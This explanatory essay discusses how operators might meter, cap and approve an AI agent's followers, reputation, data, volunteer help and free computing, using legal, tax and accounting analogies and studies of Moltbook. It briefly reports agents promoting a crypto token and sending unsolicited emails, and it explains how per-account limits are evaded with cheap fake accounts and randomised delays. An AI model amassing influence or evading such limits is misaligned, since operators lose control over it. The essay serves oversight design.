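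The main defense of the volunteer exemption is that people should be free to take part in politics. In *Buckley v. Valeo* (1976), the Supreme Court upheld limits on what volunteers could spend on travel and events. According to the FEC, the Court accepted that Congress could encourage citizens to participate while guarding against corruption by large contributions.

Pricing volunteers' time would interfere with that freedom. At $34.79 an hour, a person would reach the $3,500 limit after about 100 hours of knocking on doors, and a lawyer who normally charges $350 an hour would have to stop giving advice after ten hours. That seems a good reason not to count volunteer hours toward the limit, even though officials could easily price them.

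The rules for foreign volunteers set a limit in another way, by restricting what volunteers do without putting a value on their work. Foreign volunteers may hand out leaflets and attend strategy meetings, but they may not take part in the campaign's decisions.

Information is harder to price than printed materials. When Robert Mueller investigated Russian interference in the 2016 election, he considered whether Donald Trump Jr. had broken the law by meeting a Russian lawyer who offered damaging information about Clinton. According to Axios' *FEC considers making "valuable information" a campaign contribution* (2019), Mueller found it too difficult to establish that the information was worth more than the law's $2,000 threshold. The Congressional Research Service points out that foreigners may not donate printed materials to a campaign even when their value is tiny or hard to determine. The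 civil penalties for breaking this ban depend on how much the gift was worth, so it still has to be valued.

### Barter, favors and time banks

US income tax applies to barter. If a lawyer writes a will for a house painter and he paints her office in return, each must report the fair market value of what they received as income. If both jobs would normally cost $600, each reports $600. If barter were untaxed, people could avoid tax by trading work instead of paying each other.

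The newsletter agent could barter too. If it gives a seed seller an advertisement that normally costs $200 and gets $200 worth of bulbs in return, the operator has $200 of income to report, but the agent's spending total is still $0.

If a gardener mentions the newsletter at her club because the agent once answered her question, neither side owes tax. They never agreed on an exchange, and a tax inspector would have trouble finding any record of one. Income tax also doesn't apply to what people make for their own use. A gardener has no income from the tomatoes she eats, but if she trades some for a neighbor's eggs, in principle they both have income.

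Accountants also try to put a market price on a swap. Under IAS 38, a firm that exchanges one intangible asset for another normally records the new one at fair value. If the firm can't reliably measure the fair value of either asset, or the swap won't noticeably change its future cash flows, it uses the recorded value of the asset it gave up. If the newsletter swapped its subscriber list for another publisher's and nobody could reliably value either list, it would record the new one at $0 because it had never recorded the old one as an asset.

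A time bank falls between barter and favors. Members earn one credit for each hour they spend helping another member, and can exchange it for an hour of help from anyone in the group. The Internal Revenue Service (IRS) taxes trades made through commercial barter exchanges, which work in a similar way. But American time banks generally treat their credits as untaxed, relying on letters that the IRS sent to individual programs in the 1980s.

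There are reasonable arguments for this treatment. An hour of legal advice earns the same credit as an hour of dog walking, so credits don't follow market prices, and members have no legal right to repayment. But an IRS letter protects only the program that asked for it, so a time bank whose members mainly exchange professional services can't be sure of the same treatment.

A time-bank credit is much like Coleman's credit slip, except that it is written down. The group can count how many hours each member owes without deciding what an hour is worth.

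### When the rules use a dollar figure

The table brings these cases together.

| What somebody has | When it gets a dollar figure | When the rules leave it out |
|---|---|---|
| A subscriber list | Somebody buys it, or gives it to a federal campaign | Its maker keeps it |
| A firm's reputation and loyal customers | Somebody buys the whole firm | The firm keeps the same owner |
| Skilled work | A charity would otherwise have bought it, or the worker barters it | A volunteer gives it to a campaign |
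| A favor | Both sides agreed on an exchange | Nobody promised anything in return |

In most of these cases, the rules put a dollar figure on something when it changes hands or has a close market price. Elton John's concert met both conditions, since he gave it to the campaign and people usually pay him to sing, but Congress had excluded such gifts to protect people's freedom to volunteer. Accountants leave out a firm's own reputation because they don't trust any figure for it.

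### Where the comparison with agents fails

An exemption for unpaid work is easier to accept when people do the work, because their free time is limited, whereas an AI agent can repeat a cheap task thousands of times. At the prices used earlier, $80 buys about 7,300 forum posts a month. If a volunteer needed five minutes for each post, which is a guess, the same posts would take about 608 hours, more than three people working full time could do in a month.

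The "usual and normal charge" doesn't give those posts a clear value either, because the tokens cost $80 while 608 volunteer hours would be worth about $21,000. The price of the printer's leaflets was at least a fair guide to how much he had helped.

The argument for protecting volunteers concerns citizens' freedom to take part in politics, so it doesn't extend to the agent. The FEC has interpreted "individual" in the volunteer exemption to include foreigners, but including software would be a much bigger step. It's less clear whether the exemption would apply if a person used an agent to send thousands of emails for a candidate, since the person could claim to be the volunteer.

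The people who help an agent have freedoms worth protecting. If the operator allows its newsletter only 12 moderators, a thirteenth volunteer can't moderate it. But this restricts people much less than a law against helping a candidate does, because the operator is only declining help with its own newsletter.

The accountants' reasons don't fit AI agents well either. They leave out loyal customers because a firm can't control them. An operator would still have reason to worry about an agent's influence, since 8,000 readers may follow its advice even though it has no legal right to their attention. Accountants also wait for a sale before they record a reputation, but an agent can use its reputation without selling it, as Truth Terminal did when it promoted GOAT.

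## Which of these resources can be metered on an AI agent?

An operator who wants to limit an agent's reputation or following without waiting for a sale needs a meter, which is a count that someone other than the agent keeps and that can be capped.

A household electricity meter is a good model. It counts in a fixed unit, the kilowatt-hour. The electricity company reads it, so nobody relies on the customer's word. It sits on the wire into one house, so it leaves out the neighbors' use. Tampering with it is hard. And a kilowatt-hour runs a ten-watt bulb for 100 hours in anybody's house. A meter for an agent's resources should meet the same five requirements:

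- **Countable unit:** two people who count separately get the same number.
- **Outside observer:** somebody other than the agent takes the count.
- **Attribution:** the count covers everything this agent has and nothing that belongs to others.
- **Resistance to faking:** it is hard to change the count without changing the resource.
- **Steady link:** twice the count means roughly twice as much that the agent can do.

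The table scores the six resources. The scores are rough judgments based on the cases described so far.

| Resource | Countable unit | Outside observer | Attribution | Resistance to faking | Steady link |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Followers | Yes | Yes | Partly | No | No |
| Reputation | Partly | Yes | Partly | Partly | No |
| Goodwill | No | No | No | No | No |
| Data | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly | No |
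| Volunteer help | Yes | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly |
| Free computing | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes | Partly |

The platform counts *followers* for each account, but an agent may have other accounts. The count also doesn't measure how much followers are worth to the agent, since fake ones are cheap to buy and real ones vary widely. One real follower gave Truth Terminal $50,000, while most gave nothing.

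*Reputation* has units such as karma, ratings and merged pull requests, but nobody can convert one into another. The site that awards them keeps the record under a name, and an operator can put a new model behind that name. OpenClaw contributors raised their counts by copying other people's work, whereas an eBay rating at least requires a sale. Up to 17 good ratings had no measurable effect on what a new eBay seller earned, so a reputation's value doesn't rise steadily with the count.

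*Goodwill* is hard to meter because it has no unit and only the people who feel it could report it. Those people may be grateful to the operator or the model's developer instead of the agent. A survey can also easily overstate goodwill, because kind things are easy to say. In one experiment, people rated cooperative agents as very likable but still took advantage of them.

*Data* can be measured in records or gigabytes, but a summary that an agent keeps rewriting has no clear number of records. Staff can count only what is in storage they can open, so they miss copies in the agent's other accounts. An agent can also reword a fact so that a search misses it. Size is also a poor measure of value, since one sentence about when seed sellers settle their budgets may be more useful than 10,000 old forum threads.

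*Volunteer help* can be measured in hours, but somebody has to be there to record them. When a volunteer brought her own friends to the Bronx cleanup, it was unclear how many of their hours to credit to the agents. An afternoon of work is harder to fake than a sign-up form, which anyone can fill in. An hour of comment moderation achieves about the same each week, but an hour of a popular blogger's help might achieve far more.

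*Free computing* is measured in hours or tokens, which the provider counts automatically. The agent can't alter the total, but the provider sees only its own accounts. A GPU-hour always provides about the same amount of calculation on a given chip, but the agent may produce nothing useful with it, or a post that attracts 2,000 subscribers.

### Limits in natural units

An operator can limit some resources without pricing them. It might allow an agent three accounts, ten messages a week to strangers, 30 hours of computing and 500 contact records. Software can track each of these and block any use beyond the limit, just as it blocks a purchase above a dollar cap.

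Such limits do change what agents do, judging by Moltbook, a social network for AI agents that opened in late January 2026. A typical agent there runs on OpenClaw, which by default fetches a checklist from Moltbook every 30 minutes and carries it out. *Form Without Function* (Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar et al., 2026) compares 41 saved copies of Moltbook's instructions with 40 days of activity, about 1.3 million posts and 6.7 million comments. The agents' behavior changed at once when Moltbook introduced a rate limit or a content filter, but advice to upvote good posts or stay on topic had little effect until Moltbook made it a step in the checklist.

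Moltbook didn't introduce these changes as a controlled experiment, so other events may explain part of the shifts. Still, an operator who wants at most ten messages a week would do better to set the limit in the software that sends them than to ask the agent to limit itself.

Limiting activity doesn't reliably limit influence. On ClawPrint, the small blogging site for agents, Claude Opus wrote 187,270 of the 187,460 comments, or about 56 for each of the 3,366 posts Tekofsky reports. Even if all 190 other comments were replies to Opus, it got one reply for every 986 comments it wrote. At the earlier estimate of 1.1 cents per post, its comments would have cost about $2,060, roughly four times what the whole charity drive raised.

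A limit on comments would have restrained Opus, which had almost no influence on ClawPrint, but would hardly have affected Truth Terminal, which got its grant when it had a few dozen followers.

The comments on Moltbook seem to have had little influence either. Zerhoudi and colleagues found that 97.3% of them received no upvotes and that 91.4% of authors never returned to the discussions under their posts. Only 3.3% of interactions went both ways, compared with 22% to 60% on sites for humans.

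Counting the responses an agent gets would be better than counting what it writes. *MoltGraph* (2026), a dataset of Moltbook activity, is built for studying questions such as whether one agent's comments tend to draw follow-up actions from others. But an operator with several agents can have them respond to each other. *The Moltbook Illusion* (Li, 2026) found that four accounts had written 32% of all comments in an early sample of Moltbook data, at intervals of about 12 seconds, which suggested coordination.

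Quotas are still worth having. One of 100 comments a day would have spared ClawPrint nearly all of Opus's comments, whatever their influence.

### Who is behind an account?

None of the six resources scored a full "Yes" for attribution, and Moltbook shows how misleading a count can be without it. The site reported 1.5 million registered agents. *Hacking Moltbook*, by the security company Wiz, reports that the site's database was open to anyone and showed about 17,000 human owners, or 88 agents per person. *Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (2026) counted about 185,000 agents that had posted or commented, some 12% of those registered.

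Neowin reports that Gal Nagli, a researcher at Wiz, was able to create more than 400,000 accounts because nothing limited how quickly he could open them. He told Fortune (2026) that he could register a million in minutes.

An outside observer also has to protect the count from tampering. Wiz could edit posts on Moltbook, and it warned that the same vulnerability cast doubt on the site's votes and karma. One agent's database record showed a karma of 502,223 but only 18 followers, so an operator who checked only karma would have thought the agent was very popular.

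Li tried to work out from timing alone which agents were acting on their own. A scheduler produces fairly even gaps between posts, while a person who prompts an agent now and then produces uneven ones. Li divided the standard deviation of each agent's gaps by their average. A result below 0.5 suggested that the agent was acting on its own, and one above 1 suggested that a person was involved.

Li could calculate this for 7,807 agents. About 27% looked autonomous, 37% looked human-prompted and 37% fell in between, so only about 4,900 of the 22,020 agents in the data got even a tentative label. The method passed one test. After a 44-hour shutdown, people had to reconnect their agents by hand, and 88% of the agents that posted in the first six hours had uneven timing, compared with 37% overall. But anyone who wanted to defeat the method could add random delays, as the Zurich researchers did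 on Reddit.

An identity scheme would make such guesswork unnecessary. Arbel and colleagues separate two tasks for such a scheme. *Thin* identity connects each action to a responsible human, and *thick* identity distinguishes agents from one another. The second task is harder because agents can copy themselves, run on several models at once or disappear.

They propose the "A-corp", a company that humans own and AIs run. Every action an AI took for the company would need a digital certificate, and the law would not treat an action without one as the company's. This would solve thin identity, at least for actions inside the scheme. For thick identity, they rely on incentives. They expect that AIs in charge of a company's money would share control only with AIs that have the same goals, so each company would come to act like a single agent. Nobody has tested this prediction about future agents.

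Parts of such a scheme exist. Harvard's Applied Social Media Lab has a prototype wallet that lets two parties exchange signed records of their relationship and lets a community vouch for those records. Its developers discussed the idea with Linux kernel maintainers, who, like other open-source maintainers, have to decide which strangers to trust.

An operator can't set up such a system alone. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, finds that controls move out of the operator's reach when agents work on the open internet. It lists agent identity standards among the things that are still missing. The newsletter's operator can label its own agent, but it can't make the gardening forum check labels.

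Identity schemes could also make an agent's reputation more valuable. At present, 40 accepted contributions on one forum count for little on other sites. If other sites could verify those contributions, the agent could use the same record to gain access to many of them.

### What a fake account costs

An operator could add followers to a dollar total by assigning them a price. The best price data available is for fake accounts. Most platforms text new users a code to check that they are human, and vendors with thousands of SIM cards sell ways around this check.

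The Cambridge Online Trust and Safety Index tracks what vendors charge. Its team identified 17 vendors and focused on the ten with the most web traffic. Software then collects prices and stock from a few of these for each combination of platform and country. The index includes five vendors according to its *Methodology*, but four according to the university's later announcement.

The index weights each price by the number of verifications for sale at that price. If 900 are available at 10 cents and 100 at 50 cents, the average is 14 cents rather than 30. This keeps a small, expensive vendor from distorting the figure.

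Prices vary enormously between countries. University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms* gives these averages for the year to July 2025:

| Country of the phone number | Average price of one verification |
|---|---|
| Japan | $4.93 |
| Australia | $3.24 |
| United States | $0.26 |
| United Kingdom | $0.10 |
| Russia | $0.08 |

Prices also vary between platforms. The global average was 8 cents for Meta, 10 cents for X and Instagram, 11 cents for TikTok and LinkedIn, 89 cents for Telegram and $1.02 for WhatsApp. In the 30 days before national elections, prices rose by an average of 12% on Telegram and 15% on WhatsApp.

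Verifying 8,000 fake accounts at X's price would cost $800. That amount doesn't reflect what the newsletter's 8,000 subscribers are worth, because fake accounts don't garden, buy bulbs or tell their friends about the newsletter. The price also depends on factors unrelated to a subscriber's value, such as SIM costs and photo ID rules, which make verification 19 times as expensive in Japan as in the United States.

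The index is more useful for estimating how easily someone could get around a per-account limit. Suppose a platform allows each account ten messages a day. Twenty extra accounts at 10 cents each would add 200 messages a day for $2. At WhatsApp's price, the accounts would cost $20.40.

Failed verifications can raise the cost of each working account. When the Cambridge team tried to verify fake US Facebook accounts, it succeeded 21% of the time with one large vendor and over 90% with another. At 10 cents per attempt, a working account costs about 48 cents with the first vendor and 11 cents with the second.

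Fakes can also attract real support. Zerhoudi and colleagues cite a randomised experiment on a human platform in which a single upvote made further upvotes 32% more likely. According to the index's methodology page, €10 buys 10,000 fake likes. The value still comes from the real people who then add their own support, and the price of the likes can't be used to predict how many will.

### Approval before the agent cashes in

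An operator can also leave the resource uncounted and watch for the moment when the agent turns it into something else. The agent would then need a person's approval before it

- accepts a gift
- promotes an asset, such as a cryptocurrency
- sells or shares data
- takes on new access rights, such as a moderator's
- asks somebody for a favor in return for earlier help.

Metering resources only when they change hands has the advantage that nobody needs to know what a follower is worth. Tax rules for barter and accounting rules for brands also apply only when something is exchanged. The operator may already have a way to do this, since payment cards for agents let a person approve purchases.

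Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Virtual Agent Economies*, similarly suggest that if agents trade in a currency of their own, people may need to oversee its exchange for ordinary money. An agent might also exchange the currency for an "action budget", an allowance of things it may do in the real world. But they warn that systems which make thousands of decisions in an instant are often too fast for people to oversee in real time, so operators must set many of the rules in advance.

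The newsletter agent wouldn't cause that problem, because it might receive a gift or an advertising offer only a few times a week. The agent's own requests for favors would be harder to handle. "Could you mention us at your garden club?" clearly needs approval, but "Could you tell me which variety that is?" also asks for unpaid help, and an agent that had to wait for permission to ask it would be tiresome to talk to.

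Approval also depends on the person who gives it. Andy Ayrey's approval of Truth Terminal's posts didn't stop the account from promoting GOAT.

Even a careful approver would miss influence that the agent uses without a transaction. Suppose the newsletter reports that a brand of slug pellets harms hedgehogs, and 800 readers stop buying it. Nobody paid the agent, received data or did it a favor, so the operator never got an approval request. The readers and the hedgehogs benefit if the report is right, but if it is wrong, a manufacturer loses 800 customers because of the error. The operator could insist on approving every issue, but a person would then have to do the work of an editor.

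### Who keeps the followers afterwards?

To limit what an agent owns and how long it keeps access, the operator registers every account, mailing list and free-computing login in the operator's name and lends the agent access. When the task ends, staff change the passwords, then delete what the agent gathered or give it to someone else.

This stops an agent from using last month's audience for a task that nobody has given it. But the operator keeps the 8,000 readers unless staff delete the subscriber list. If the operator gives the login to a new agent the next morning, that agent starts with everything the previous one built up. The rule limits what one agent can accumulate, but not the operator's influence. Deleting the list would remove the resource, but the subscribers would lose a newsletter they had asked for.

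Some resources don't transfer with the login, such as readers' attachment to the old agent and any data it copied to accounts the operator doesn't know about.

Expiry can also weaken good conduct, because an agent that will lose its reputation on 30 June has little reason to protect it in June, like Cabral's seller at the last sale. Arbel and colleagues favor letting A-corps hold property partly because an AI with something to lose has a reason to obey the law. An operator can reduce this problem by taking over the account when the task ends, since the operator then still has a reputation to lose and a reason to supervise the agent until the last day.

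### Counting outcomes instead of assets

Researchers have also tried to measure power directly, by what an agent can bring about. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, defines power as the range of probabilities an agent can give to different outcomes. This definition applies equally to power that comes from money, followers or a friend on the staff.

Suppose the gardening forum is about to adopt one of three rules on links to newsletters. It will allow them freely, ban them or allow one a week. If nobody interferes, each rule has a one-in-three chance. Now compare four agents:

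- An *unknown* agent can't change these chances.
- An agent with a *moderator friend* can rule out any one rule, which leaves the other two at 50% each.
- An agent with a *following* can raise any one rule to 60%, which leaves the others at 20% each.
- An agent in *full control* can choose the rule.

Tarsney considers a measure that averages the highest probability the agent can give to each possible event. Here an event is either a single rule or a pair, such as "anything except a ban". The agent with a following can bring any single rule to 60% and any pair to 80%. There are three of each, so its score is

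(3 × 0.6 + 3 × 0.8) / 6 = 0.70

This leaves out the events "no rule" and "some rule", whose chances never change.

Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, count roughly how many goals somebody can reach. They designed the measure for people, so that an AI could be told to protect human power, but the arithmetic works for an agent too. If each rule is one goal, and p is the highest chance of reaching it, a simple version of their measure is

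power = log₂(sum of p² over all the goals)

The result is in bits. Someone who can reach any of k goals with certainty has log₂ k bits, so a free choice between two goals is one bit. A negative number means very little control.

| Agent | Best chance of a rule it wants | Average measure | Heitzig and Potham's measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unknown | 33% | 0.50 | −1.58 bits |
| Moderator friend | 50% | 0.75 | −0.42 bits |
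| Following | 60% | 0.70 | 0.11 bits |
| Full control | 100% | 1.00 | 1.58 bits |

The measures agree about the top and bottom of the table but disagree about the middle, where the ranking depends on what the agent wants. An agent that only wants to avoid a ban is better off with the moderator friend, who can rule one out, than with the following, which could only reduce the chance to 20%. If the agent only wants free linking, the following is more useful because it offers a 60% chance instead of 50%.

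Tarsney uses a choice of this kind to prove that if we know almost nothing about an agent's goals, no complete ranking of situations by power can always predict which one the agent is more likely to choose. So we couldn't rely on a single power score to predict what an agent with unknown goals will try to get.

A larger obstacle is that the probabilities above are invented. Calculating them for a real agent would require knowing how forum members, readers, staff and other agents would respond to everything it might do. Heitzig and Potham assume that the AI already has a good model of the world that supplies these predictions, but nobody has such a model for the open internet. Even listing the outcomes is impractical, since 20 yes-or-no questions about the forum's future have over a million possible combinations of answers.

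An operator can still measure one effect at a time. It could have the agent recommend a dahlia to a random half of the subscribers and compare how many in each half buy it. That would be good evidence of the newsletter's influence on dahlia sales, but not of whether the same readers would sign a petition.

### Limits for the newsletter agent

The four methods work better together. The next table combines them for the newsletter agent. The numbers are illustrative, and another operator might reasonably double or halve them.

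| Limit | Who counts or approves | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| One forum account, one X account and one mailing-service account, all in the operator's name | Staff, who open the accounts | Accounts the agent opens elsewhere |
| Five forum posts a day, under a name that discloses the AI | The software that posts them | How far members trust the posts |
| One issue of the newsletter a week | The mailing service | What readers do after reading it |
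| Ten first messages a week to strangers, with no follow-up unless they reply | The software that sends them | Whether the recipients welcome them |
| Free computing only from accounts on a list, within their quotas | The provider | What the agent makes with it |
| One subscriber list, 500 other contacts and one memory file | Staff, who read the file each month | Copies and reworded facts |
| 60 hours a month of volunteer moderation | The moderators, who log their hours | Help that readers give without being asked |
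| Approval for gifts, advertising, asset promotions, data sales, new access rights and requests for favors | A member of staff | Influence without a transaction |
| Access ends with the task | Staff, who change the passwords | Goodwill, and what the operator gains |

Goodwill has no line of its own in the table because the operator has nothing to count. The approval rule covers only the agent's requests. If a grateful gardener recommends the newsletter to 200 club members without being asked, the agent gains from her goodwill, but only the subscriber count in the table changes.

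The limit on issues also allows more email as the newsletter gains subscribers. One issue a week is about 35,000 emails a month with 8,000 subscribers and about 70,000 with 16,000. The operator could review the arrangement whenever the list doubles. A cap on subscribers would be stricter, but it would conflict with the operator's goal of gaining subscribers.

The first line in the table is important because nearly every other count is kept per account. An agent that opens a second forum account can make ten posts a day and still appear to stay within its limit. An operator can make it harder to open extra accounts by having staff receive the verification codes and by giving the agent no other phone number or email address. Preventing it completely would require help from the platforms.

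### What the limits cost

These limits would take up staff time. Thirty approvals a month, at two minutes each, would take a person an hour. At the earlier value of $34.79 for a volunteer's hour, that is about a third of the agent's $100 budget. Reading the memory file and checking the accounts would take more time.

The limits also prevent some useful work. If frost damages everybody's dahlias on the same day, the sixth person to ask for help has to wait until the next day. The AI Village's ban on contacting people first was reasonable after the thank-you emails, but it also stopped agents from sending bug reports to programmers who would have liked them.

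Capping trust itself would be worse, because much of the reputation an agent gains by answering questions well is a by-product of work that people want. If the operator told the agent to stop at 40 accepted contributions, the agent could comply only by no longer answering or by giving answers bad enough for the forum to reject.

For this reason, it seems better to limit what an agent does with its followers and reputation than to limit their size. The newsletter can have any number of subscribers, but a person should decide whether the agent may sell them a cryptocurrency. Limits should also be stricter where mistakes are hard to undo. The agent can correct a bad article about slug pellets, but a harmful change to widely used software may reach thousands of computers before anyone notices.

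An operator might relax the quotas after a few months without complaints, for instance by allowing ten forum posts a day. Dropping the approval requirement for new access rights on the same evidence would be unwise. The xz-utils attacker contributed for about two years before releasing the harmful versions, so a few months of good behavior is weak evidence about what an agent would do with more access.
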